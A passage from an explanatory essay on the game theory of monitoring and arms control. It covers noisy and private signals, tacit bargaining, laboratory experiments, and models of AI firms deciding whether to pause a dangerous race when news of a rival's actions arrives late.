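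Even that conclusion matters only if a temporary lead over a paused leader is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before either side finishes. In the main example, suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits for all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster once it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, there would be no decisive breakout to deter.

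### Would the victim respond?

Monitoring deters a violation only if the violator expects the victim to act on what it detects. In Gan's game, the leader gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. But if mutual racing carried a 55 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, restarting would be worth only 0.55. The leader would then keep waiting even after seeing the breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower.

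Under the still more dangerous assumptions of the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan calculates an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race survivable enough. By month 10.4, the time to respond is too short for affordable monitoring. The threat could therefore support an agreement only between those two dates.

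Making a race less dangerous does not solve the problem. If the risk of a full-speed race is 28 percent, the threat to start one is credible from the first day, but the countries gain less by avoiding it and will pay less for monitoring. An agreement is then possible only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Greater danger makes both sides willing to spend more to avoid a race, but also more reluctant to punish each other by starting one.

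### Why patient, well-informed states may still arm

Two states might be unable to disarm even if they can see each other's weapons and respond to every violation. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm and may attack each other. Arms also improve a state's bargaining position in other disputes. The two states can agree to limit this competition, but only up to the point where one of them would rather fight than keep the agreement. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

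A simplified calculation shows how such a constraint can work. Two very patient states each have an income of 1 per period, out of which they pay for arms. Either can add arms worth 0.1 before the other reacts and then attack. The attacker's chance of victory equals its share of all arms. The winner has an income of 1.2 from then on and needs no more arms, while the loser gets nothing.

| Arms of each state | Value of peace | Chance that a surprise attack wins | Value of attacking |
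|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 56% | 0.68 |

With no arms, each state would attack. If each has 0.1 in arms, both prefer peace to war. At 0.35 each, a surprise attack is less likely to win, but arms consume so much income that both states would rather fight a war that might end the expense. Fearon describes a feedback in which a state that arms to deter its rival lowers its own value for living with the status quo. This makes the state more dangerous to its rival, which then needs more arms too. Unlike in the spiral of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither state here is uncertain about the other's aims.

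As in Fearon's earlier model, faster detection would let both states manage with fewer arms. They still could not disarm completely as long as any surprise was possible, because even a small force would defeat an unarmed rival.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues try to explain why disarmed peace is so rare even among patient states. Their model assumes that diplomacy never fails, so two states that see each other's arms always reach the best available equilibrium. Each period, the states buy arms that last only for that period, then either divide a disputed resource in proportion to their arms or fight over it.

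If no war can remove a rival for good, patience makes peace easier to sustain, as in standard repeated games. Let the resource be worth 1 per period, and suppose that war destroys none of it. Disarmed peace gives each state 0.5 per period. A state that buys a token force against an unarmed rival takes the whole resource once, but the two then fight every period, which leaves each with 0.25 after paying for arms. With discount factor δ, peace holds if 0.5 ≥ (1 − δ) + 0.25δ, so δ must be at least 2/3.

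The result reverses if a victor sometimes has the chance to eliminate its rival permanently. Suppose this chance arises in one period out of ten, elimination costs 5, and war destroys a fifth of that period's resource. When the chance arises, attacking a disarmed rival has an average value per period of

(1 − δ)(0.8 − 5) + δ.

At δ = 0.9 this is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from peace, and the states can remain disarmed. At δ = 0.95 it is 0.74. Arming in self-defence cannot close that gap, and the model's conditions then make war unavoidable at the first opportunity. Eliminating a rival brings a large initial loss and a permanent gain, so it appeals most to patient states. The threat of later punishment cannot deter the attacker, because the rival does not survive to carry it out. Better monitoring cannot help either, because both sides already see everything.

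If the loser can recover, patience supports peace again. With a 10 percent chance of recovery each period, the attack in the second case is worth only 0.21, because the victor must expect renewed fighting. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite Iraq, which spent a decade rebuilding after its forces were destroyed in 1991, as a case of temporary elimination. No one knows whether an AI lead would be permanent or temporary, and this affects the chances of an agreement at least as much as the quality of its inspections does.

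Well-informed states may also arm when the stakes rise. Suppose again that neither state can eliminate the other and war destroys nothing, but that the resource is worth 5 in one period out of ten and 1 in the others. A surprise attack is most tempting in the valuable periods, so complete disarmament requires δ of at least 0.88 instead of 0.67. At δ = 0.8, both states can stay disarmed in ordinary periods under the model's equations, but each must spend about 0.09 on arms when the stakes are high. Those arms keep the peace by making a surprise attack less profitable. A monitor that counted only weapons would record an arms race even though neither state had broken the agreement.

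## Can cooperation survive when signals about the rival are noisy?

So far, inspectors could miss a violation but never raised a false alarm. Now suppose an alarm sounds with probability f in a period when both sides comply, and with a higher probability q when one of them cheats. Both sides hear the alarm, so monitoring is public, but the alarm does not show whether anyone cheated or, if so, who.

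The two sides hold back until an alarm sounds. They then hold a public lottery that starts a permanent race with probability ρ. If v is each side's average payoff per period,

v = (1 − δ)C + δ[v − fρ(v − R)].

A side that cheats once gains T − C and raises the chance of an alarm from f to q, so restraint holds if

(1 − δ)(T − C) ≤ δ(q − f)ρ(v − R).

Races after false alarms are costly, so the best agreement sets ρ just high enough to make the two sides of this condition equal. Substituting into the first equation gives

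v = C − f(T − C)/(q − f).

Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the states also need enough patience:

δ ≥ (T − C)/[(1 − f)(T − C) + (q − f)(C − R)].

The table uses payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, with δ = 0.9 and q = 40 percent.

| False alarms per period | Payoff | Lowest workable δ | Chance that an alarm starts a race | Average periods until the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.71 | 28% | Never |
| 2% | 1.95 | 0.74 | 31% | 162 |
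| 5% | 1.86 | 0.77 | 37% | 54 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 0.83 | 56% | 18 |

At a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, a discount factor of 0.9 is no longer high enough to sustain cooperation. At 20 percent, the agreement yields no higher payoff than racing, and no discount factor can sustain it.

The loss from false alarms also equals (T − C)/(q/f − 1), so it depends on how many times more likely an alarm is under cheating than under compliance. Doubling both detections and false alarms would not raise the payoff, although less patient states could then keep the agreement. Patience above the minimum does not raise the payoff either, because a smaller chance of a race is enough to deter a more patient state, but that state also cares more about a future race.

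### Why the innocent pay

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, because neither side would gain by it. Every alarm is therefore false, and both sides know it. They still have to race after some alarms, because a side that expected the other to ignore every alarm would cheat. Each is willing to race because it expects the other to race.

Cartels face the same problem. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) analysed firms that see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly produced too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms limit output while the price stays above a trigger level. When the price falls below that level, they fight a price war for a fixed time, even though no firm has cheated, and then return to the agreement.

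States could limit their retaliation in the same way. At δ = 0.9, a four-period race after every alarm is long enough to deter cheating if the false-alarm rate is 2 percent, and an eight-period race is long enough if the rate is 10 percent. The payoffs are 1.94 and 1.66, almost as high as with the lottery. They would be 1.85 and 1.53 if the first alarm always started a permanent race. The temporary races sustain the agreement by deterring cheating, although an outsider might take them as evidence that it had failed.

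### Better signals and slower reviews

Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that if one public signal in a repeated game is a noisier version of another, the more accurate signal supports every pure-strategy equilibrium payoff that the noisier one supports, and possibly more. This holds because players who see the more accurate signal could add the noise themselves.

This reasoning does not carry over to a single encounter. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) describe a one-shot deterrence game in which a defender wants to retaliate only against a real attack. Suppose that better intelligence divides a single alarm into "probable attack" and "certain attack". A defender who would have retaliated after the single alarm may now hesitate after "probable attack", which makes attacking more attractive. In the repeated race, the states can agree to treat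 both alarms alike, because each races after an alarm only because it expects the other to, whatever it thinks the alarm means.

But seeing signals sooner can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. All three have the same effect under perfect monitoring. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two hinder it if the interest rate is already low.

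The case with 10 percent false alarms and 40 percent detection shows why. If both sides learn the results only every second period, they risk a race only when alarms sounded in both periods. Cheating once raises the chance of a double alarm from 1 to 4 percent, the same fourfold increase as before. But the threat of one race now deters cheating in two periods, so the expected loss from racing is spread over both. At δ = 0.98, the payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.83.

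Because double alarms are rare, the punishment after one must be much heavier, and the lowest δ that sustains cooperation rises from 0.83 to almost 0.98. Neither side can learn the first period's result early, because a state that knew the period had passed without an alarm could cheat in the second without risk of punishment. This doesn't contradict Kandori's theorem, which compares signals of different quality that arrive at the same time. Waiting helps because the signals are noisy, so there is no reason to delay accurate reports.

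Cooperation also depends on the kind of news players receive. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) reviews results for players who can change their actions very often, receive news as isolated events, and all respond to it in the same way. They can cooperate fully if the news includes unmistakable evidence of cheating, but they do no better than in a one-shot game if the only news is evidence of good behaviour. Occasional proof that a rival had built a missile would therefore do much more to sustain cooperation than occasional proof that it had dismantled one.

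### When the signal shows who cheated

If there is a single alarm and either state could have set it off, the states have little choice but to punish both. Suppose instead that there is a separate alarm for each state. If the alarm for A sounds, the agreement could allow B a few more weapons for a while. A would lose, which is necessary to deter it from cheating, but B would gain, so most of the value would stay with the two states. Over a long period, false alarms about A and B would roughly cancel out.

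Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem based on this idea in 1994. If public signals can statistically reveal each player's deviations and distinguish them from the other players' deviations, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation. A single alarm doesn't show which player deviated, which is why more patience did not help in the first table.

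Some real cartels seem to have understood this. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the experimental paper on the three kinds of monitoring, cites research on the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members worked hard to share sales figures and used sales between firms to transfer profits. These transfers let a cartel compensate members without a price war.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the 1994 theorem to companies that agree to share information about their security breaches. Each company would rather hear about the others' breaches and hide its own. A public rating of each company's reports, even an inaccurate one, can support full disclosure if the companies are patient enough.

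Assigning blame is harder with several suspects. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a model in which a defender has to work out which of several countries launched an attack. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less after each attack. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too.

The theorem also assumes that the same game is played every period, which does not hold when arms or knowledge accumulate. Versions for changing games typically require that play can return to earlier conditions, but a technical discovery is hard to undo. In Curello's model, partners improve a shared technology through hidden effort. Everyone sees each innovation and who made it, yet no punishment for slacking can be sustained in the symmetric equilibrium. The partners are collaborators, so the result has limited direct relevance to rivals,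 but it is a reason not to assume that patient players can always cooperate when signals are noisy.

### When neither side knows what the other saw

Suppose each side sees only its own signal about the other. A starts by holding back, expects B to do the same, and plans to race if it sees a sign of cheating. When such a sign appears, A has good reason to think it is false, since it expected B to comply. B probably does not know that A has seen it. If A races, B will probably see a sign of cheating by A and retaliate, so A does better to ignore the signal. But if B knows that A will ignore such signals, B can cheat.

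Under public monitoring, both players see the same alarm and so know when to start racing. Private signals give them no shared cue, and if those signals are also independent of each other, any equilibrium with some cooperation requires the players to randomise. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* describes a solution by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, in which each player randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent between holding back and racing.

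Take payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.9, and suppose that each side's signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. In one such equilibrium, a state always holds back after a good signal, and does so with probability 31 percent after a bad one. The gap of 69 percentage points comes from the formula

(T − C)/[δ(1 − 2ε)(T − R)],

where ε is the chance that a signal is wrong. (The formula applies when cheating gains the same amount whatever the rival does, as it does here.) Starting from mutual restraint, each side's average payoff is 1.88. In the long run each holds back about 84 percent of the time.

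Neither state needs to guess what the other has seen, because its two options are always equally good for it. This is also the solution's weakness, since a government would have to choose between the options with exact probabilities even though it would lose nothing by choosing differently.

Communication can also help sustain cooperation. Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved a folk theorem in 1998 for players who can report their private signals to each other, and Naghizadeh and Liu use it for companies that have no central rating system. Takuo Sugaya later showed that patient players can usually do without such reports if their signals are varied enough. In his construction, players judge each other over long blocks of periods and use their actions to pass messages. His result shows what is possible with extreme patience, but it does not suggest that governments could find such strategies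 or afford to send messages by building weapons.

Having less information about rivals can even help cooperation. In a 2018 paper on cartels, Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that firms can sometimes sustain higher profits when each sees only its own market. Seeing a rival's market helps a firm catch cheating, but it also helps the firm work out when and how cheating would be most profitable.

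The same could be true of arms. Suppose both sides see past violations perfectly, and cheating is worth 3.5 when the rival is exposed and 2.5 when it is not, with both cases equally likely. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is exposed expects 3 from cheating, and holds back if δ is at least 0.5. A state that can tell would wait to cheat until the rival is exposed, so it holds back only if δ is at least 0.6. An agreement may therefore work better if inspectors report violations but not the rival's weak points.

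### How one misreading can last

Private misreadings can keep states in conflict even when both want peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show this with a repeated stag hunt in which two states take turns moving first, and the second mover responds after seeing a signal of the first's move. Arming always produces a signal of arming, but restraint sometimes does too. Each state is either peaceful or an aggressor that always arms. For simplicity, each cares only about its payoff in the current period, so the model includes learning about the rival but not threats.

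Suppose the payoffs are those of the stag hunt used earlier, 10 percent of states are aggressors, and restraint looks like arming 5 percent of the time. A peaceful state that moves first then holds back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is an aggressor below 47 percent.

Suppose A and B are both peaceful, but B misreads A's first move. B's estimate of the probability that A is an aggressor rises from 10 to 69 percent, so B arms when its turn comes to move first. A reads this correctly but can't tell whether B is an aggressor, B misread A, or A misread B. A's estimate that B is an aggressor rises to 53 percent, so A arms too, and both then arm forever.

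If A knew that B had misread its move, A would not count B's hostile response as evidence of aggression. A would keep holding back on its turns until B read one of its moves correctly, and two peaceful states would eventually settle into peace. The two versions have the same noise and differ in whether a state knows what its rival thinks it saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar gap in the dispute over Taiwan, where most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit was consistent with the status quo and China saw it as a major escalation.

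Forgetting can end such a conflict. In another version of the model, each state acts only on its latest signal and does not know how the hostility began. The longer the two have had to fall into conflict by accident, the less a state can learn about its rival from a hostile signal, and eventually a peaceful state risks restraint again. In the numerical example, this happens every third period.

Better signals reduce arming only modestly in this version. If misreadings fall from 5 to 1 percent, a hostile signal becomes more alarming, and the states try peace again only every twelfth period. The share of periods in which at least one of two peaceful states arms falls from 10 to 6 percent. That share stays above 5.6 percent however rare misreadings become, unless the initial suspicion also falls. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators should try to reduce mistrust as well as misreadings.

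### Bargaining through build-ups

Rivals without an agreed inspection system often have to infer intentions from each other's weapons programmes. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as states' attempts to influence each other through such actions instead of formal talks. They present it as an alternative to both war and negotiation that is especially relevant to maintaining treaties.

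The earlier article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* quotes a 1985 proposal by Richard Garwin that shows what such a move might look like. The United States would build 400 small missiles and temporarily put half of its existing forces out of action by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cut would become permanent. Both the gesture and the reply would be large enough to see, and the United States could reverse the cut if no reply came.

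Smaller gestures are easy to misread. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four sources of uncertainty in arms races: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Problems of control arise when a government's forces do not do what it intends. A rival that saw their actions perfectly would then still be misled about the government's policy.

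*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulates responses to such gestures. The race begins with each state building at the rate that suits it best, whatever the other does. One type of rival matches the last change it saw, another continues its build-up regardless, and a third, cautious type answers a concession with a smaller one. If both had been adding 10 units a turn and one cut this to 6, the cautious rival would add 8. The simulation includes a bias in how states perceive each other's moves. The article reports that a larger bias than the one chosen makes tacit bargaining almost impossible.

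Bias in what each state observes can undo a concession. Suppose each state matches the additions it sees but overestimates them by 10 percent. If one state cuts its additions from 10 units to 6, its rival sees 6.6 and adds that many. The first state then sees 7.3 and adds that. By the sixth reply, additions are back above 10, although neither state meant to speed up.

One remedy is to ignore changes below a threshold. Suppose estimates of a rival's arms have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit, and a full violation adds two units. Both sides see the same estimate and race for a fixed time if it exceeds the threshold. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the formulas give the following results.

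| Threshold, in units | False alarms | Detection | Best payoff | Shortest race that deters a full violation at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1.77 | 3 periods |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.95 | 3 periods |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 1.99 | 12 periods |

A high threshold looks best if the only possible violation is large, but a state can also cheat a little at a time, which strategists call salami tactics. At a threshold of 3, a violation one tenth as large raises the chance of an alarm by less than one hundredth as much, so it is well worth the risk if it brings a tenth of the gain. At a threshold of 2, even a permanent race would not deter the smallest violations. At a threshold of 1, a four-period race would deter violations of every size, but false alarms would reduce the payoff to 1.67. States that want to tolerate honest errors therefore have to consider what a rival could gain by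 staying just inside the tolerance.

### What people do in the laboratory

People cooperate more under noisy monitoring than we would expect from the theory. In an experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, 206 people at New York University played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with perfect, public or private monitoring. After each round the game had a 10 percent chance of ending (δ = 0.9). Under public and private monitoring, each signal was wrong 10 percent of the time. Average payoffs were the same in all three versions, so only the information differed. The table shows how often the participants cooperated in the last four games of each session.

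| Monitoring | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public | 73% | 58% |
| Private | 61% | 46% |

The cooperation rate over all rounds was significantly higher under public than under perfect monitoring. Private monitoring did not differ significantly from either. According to *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber also found in 2012 that a little noise did not reduce cooperation. In their design, a player's intended move sometimes came out as the opposite one. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette instead used a signal on a continuous scale, and cooperation fell steadily as noise increased. The effect of a little noise therefore seems to depend on the form of the signal.

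The players responded to noise by becoming more lenient. The most common cooperative strategies punished the first defection under perfect monitoring, but let a single bad signal pass under public and private monitoring. When noise was greater, Aoyagi and Fréchette's participants similarly required a worse signal before punishing and accepted a less convincing one before cooperating again.

The players do not appear to have used Ely and Välimäki's solution. Its simplest form predicts that players react less strongly to more accurate signals, because a smaller reaction is then enough to deter cheating. In the experiment, players reacted most strongly under perfect monitoring.

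*Private Monitoring Revisited* compares several sets of payoffs and finds that people cooperate more with public signals, which everyone sees, than with private ones only when cooperation costs a lot relative to its benefits.

A more recent experiment gave some players a reliable way to catch cheating and found no increase in cooperation. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), 144 students at the University of Konstanz played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8. Each pair could chat for two minutes before a game. Both players then saw a signal of each player's move, and each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time.

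In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same move, so a mismatch proved that one had cheated. When one player cheated, a mismatch followed 68 percent of the time, so a mismatch works as an alarm with f = 0 and q = 0.68. In theory, cooperation required a δ of at least 0.81 in the first version and 0.54 in the second, so only players in the second should have been able to sustain it.

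In the last three games, the cooperation rate was 78 percent with matching signals and 79 percent without them. Many players understood the matching signals, which were more informative, but used them to punish. When players had cooperated and the signals showed only their partner defecting, they cooperated again 33 percent of the time if the signals proved the defection and 79 percent of the time if it might have been an error. Over five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals and by 9 points without them.

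Bao and colleagues note that δ was very close to the level at which cooperation becomes possible with independent errors, which may explain part of the result. They also suggest that the chat may have made players feel more connected. Governments may be less forgiving than students who have just chatted with each other, since a student who trusts the wrong partner loses only a little money and plays again a few minutes later.

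## How quickly must a rival's actions become known?

Accurate news about a rival can still come too late to be of use. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the acceptable delay depends only on patience and the payoffs. If a violation becomes known k periods after it happens, the violator collects T for k periods and R from then on, so restraint holds when

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, news of a rival's action can take six periods to arrive at δ = 0.9, and 68 periods at δ = 0.99, without preventing cooperation. Cooperation can also survive lags that vary at random, as long as they have an upper limit. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) describes a solution by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers in which players wait for the longest possible lag to pass before responding, so that everyone's signals have arrived.

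In a technology race, a firm can build a lasting lead, or a disaster can end the game, before news of a rival's action arrives. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analyze how this affects restraint in two 2026 papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, the news that matters is that a rival has stopped, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it is that a rival has broken an agreed pace.

### When each firm sees the other stop

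In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms in that position. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits occurs at rate λ. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

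In one of the paper's examples, a firm that moves ahead alone from a tie raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time, 0.3 from having a better product and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. If both firms advance together, neither takes customers from the other, and each firm's profits grow at 0.3. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises as 0.2e^(0.4t).

Two firms that could bind themselves would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3, because further progress would then risk more than it added. But while the disaster rate is below 0.8, a firm that is level with its rival would rather continue, even if the rival stopped. The race therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma between 0.3 and 0.8, and a stag hunt above 0.8.

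| The more advanced firm stops | Time | Disaster rate | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a binding agreement | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| At the earliest, in any equilibrium | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| At the latest, in any equilibrium | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The upper limit holds in every equilibrium if each firm sees at once when the other stops. If one firm has already stopped by time 3.5, the other gains less from continuing than it risks, so it stops too. If both are still racing at that time, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and follow immediately. A firm that continues instead gets at most what it would get by continuing after its rival had stopped. That is worse than stopping, so both stop.

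Unlike a state in a one-shot stag hunt, a firm here risks nothing by stopping first, because its rival's best reply is to stop too, which it can do immediately. The firms need no treaty and make no threats. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, where each expects the rest to follow in turn.

Even when firms observe each other instantly, they end up far from the outcome both would prefer. The lower limit of 1.9 is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. With these numbers, when one firm is designated to stop first, both stop at the upper limit, with a 78 percent chance of disaster instead of the 22 percent they would accept together. They cannot enforce the earlier date because a firm that has stopped cannot punish one that continues. Fudenberg and Koh observe that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support an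 efficient early stop, but it could also sustain races beyond the upper limit.

### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped racing. The news arrives at a rate of ω per unit of time, so the mean lag is 1/ω. The news is always accurate, but it does not reveal when the rival stopped. If the firm has heard nothing, its rival may still be racing, or it may have stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

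A simpler example isolates the effect of the lag. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the disaster rate λ is constant and above α. If the firms could see each other perfectly, both would stop at once. With r as the discount rate, three outcomes have the following values, in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time:

- If both stop now, each gets 1/r.
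- If both race for ever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), because profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes.
- If one stops and the other races until it hears, the one that stopped gets (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

In the last case, the stopped firm's profits shrink at rate β as its rival pulls ahead, and disaster can still strike. When the news arrives, the rival stops too and whatever profits remain are safe. Stopping first is worth as much as racing when the second and third values are equal:

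(r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(r + λ + β + ω).

Most terms cancel, which leaves

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which corresponds to a mean lag of 15 time units. These numbers violate the paper's condition that r should exceed α − β, but the disaster rate is high enough to keep every payoff finite.

This requirement is surprisingly lenient. At a disaster rate of 1, a race lasts one time unit on average, so news that takes 15 time units on average has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. A firm is still willing to stop because a safe future is worth 10 and a race only 1.18. If the firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a time unit is one year, and the news could take 15 years on average. That long a delay is acceptable only because a year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster.

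The longest acceptable mean lag is (λ − α + β)/(rα), and it shrinks quickly as the race becomes safer or more profitable.

| Change to the example | Longest mean lag |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Disaster rate of 2 instead of 1 | 35 |
| Disaster rate of 0.6 | 7 |
| Discount rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Own progress raises profits at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 3.9 |

If the news is slower than this threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. An immediate joint stop is also an equilibrium, since each firm still wants to stop if it is sure that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the news is faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.

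The firms may still stop late, because each would rather stop second. A firm that keeps racing until it hears that its rival has stopped ends up slightly ahead. When news is fast, that lead is worth about (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω in the example. But a firm loses about (λ − α + β)/r, also 7.5, for each unit of time that both race, so holding out much longer than the mean lag, 1/ω, is not worthwhile.

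In general, the average overshoot, meaning the progress made after firms with perfect information would have stopped, is at most a constant divided by ω once ω is large. In the example, this bound applies only when ω is above about 18.3, which means a mean lag of less than 0.055. The average overshoot is at most 0.18 at ω = 100 and at most 0.015 at ω = 1,000. Because the disaster rate is 1, these figures are also upper limits on the chance of disaster. For ω between 1/15 and 18.3, Fudenberg and Koh show that the race ends but do not say how late.

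### Waiting for proof

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop when it made sense to. Suppose instead that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. A firm can now stop together with its rival at an agreed moment, or stop first and hope that the rival follows. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes breaking the agreement to stop together more attractive, because a firm can race on until it has proof that the rival has stopped.

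This example uses the same numbers and sets the odds of a rational rival at 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. The table gives the value of each option for three speeds at which news travels. In the middle columns, a rational rival stops at the agreed moment, and in the last two, it stops only when it hears that the other firm has stopped.

| Mean lag | Stop as agreed | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race on |
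|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (ω = 0.3) | **1.51** | 1.45 | 0.88 | **1.18** |
| 1 (ω = 1) | 1.51 | **1.65** | 1.07 | **1.18** |
| 0.33 (ω = 3) | 1.51 | **1.79** | **1.27** | 1.18 |

When news is slow, the firms can agree to stop together, because a firm that waited for proof that its rival had stopped would probably suffer disaster before the proof came. At ω = 1, proof comes soon enough to be worth waiting for, so neither firm keeps to the agreement. But news is still too slow for either firm to stop first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At ω = 3, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

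The exact turning points follow from the cost of stopping beside a rival that never does, which is 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. Waiting for proof beside a rival that has stopped is worth

W = (r + ω)/[r(r + λ − α + ω)].

Rational firms can stop together if the odds multiplied by (10 − W) are at least 0.44. At odds of 0.09, they cannot do so once ω exceeds 0.43. Stopping first pays if its gain over racing against a rational rival, multiplied by the odds, exceeds 0.44, which happens only when ω exceeds 1.79. An inspectorate that cut the mean lag from three time units to one would therefore remove these firms' only way of stopping.

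Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found a different danger in frequent reports, caused by errors in the signals. Here every signal is correct, and speed does harm only because the firms doubt each other.

Even very fast news does not fully solve the problem. Above the second turning point, Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop. At odds of 0.09, this limit is 66 percent for ω = 3 and falls to about 30 percent as the lag approaches zero. If the odds are below about 0.05, every equilibrium is a race to ruin, however fast the news.

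This probably matters little for inspection design in the example, because both firms are rational in fewer than one pair in a hundred, and in every other pair at least one firm races until disaster strikes, however good the monitoring is. Faster news removes every way of stopping only when each firm puts the chance of a rational rival between about 7 and 12 percent. At higher levels of trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. The range is higher when the race is less deadly. If the disaster rate is 0.6, the formulas put it between 34 and 42 percent, which is a plausible level of trust between rivals but still a narrow range.

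### When the news is of a violation

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", which means slowing down so that safety research can catch up. A firm that has slowed down can speed up again, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, in which case disaster occurs at a rate that depends on how far ahead the leading firm is. Profits depend on α and β as before.

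If both firms start level with safety research and advance at speed g, they run no risk, and each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race at full speed with a constant disaster rate λ, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ). With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, advancing at speed g gives each firm 0.40 whatever the disaster rate, while racing gives each 0.34 at λ = 0.9 and 0.38 at λ = 0.6.

Firms may race even when each can see what the other is doing. In an example with a rising disaster rate equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9, a firm slightly in the lead gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows to the safe speed while its rival races and catches up, after which both race. It gets 0.345 if it races from the start. A firm that expects its rival to race therefore races too, and both racing and keeping to the safe speed are equilibria.

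AI firms often keep new capabilities internal before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L. What a firm develops today becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after time L. They look for Nash equilibria in which both firms keep to the safe pace, and the answer depends on the disaster rate. If the rate is constant, there are three regions:

| Disaster rate | In the example | Can both keep to the safe pace? |
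|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | No, at any lag |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Yes, if L is at most L* |
| At or above (1 − g)α | 1 or more | Yes, at any lag |

In the lowest region, both firms would rather race than keep to the safe pace, so there is no restraint for monitoring to protect. In the highest region, a firm that moved ahead of safety research would gain at most 1 in profit growth and run a disaster risk of at least 1, so it keeps to the safe pace without monitoring, even if its rival would never respond. It does this only if the rival also stays within the safe limit, because if the rival races, the danger is there anyway and slowing down alone only loses profits. Joint racing is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, at every lag and every disaster rate.

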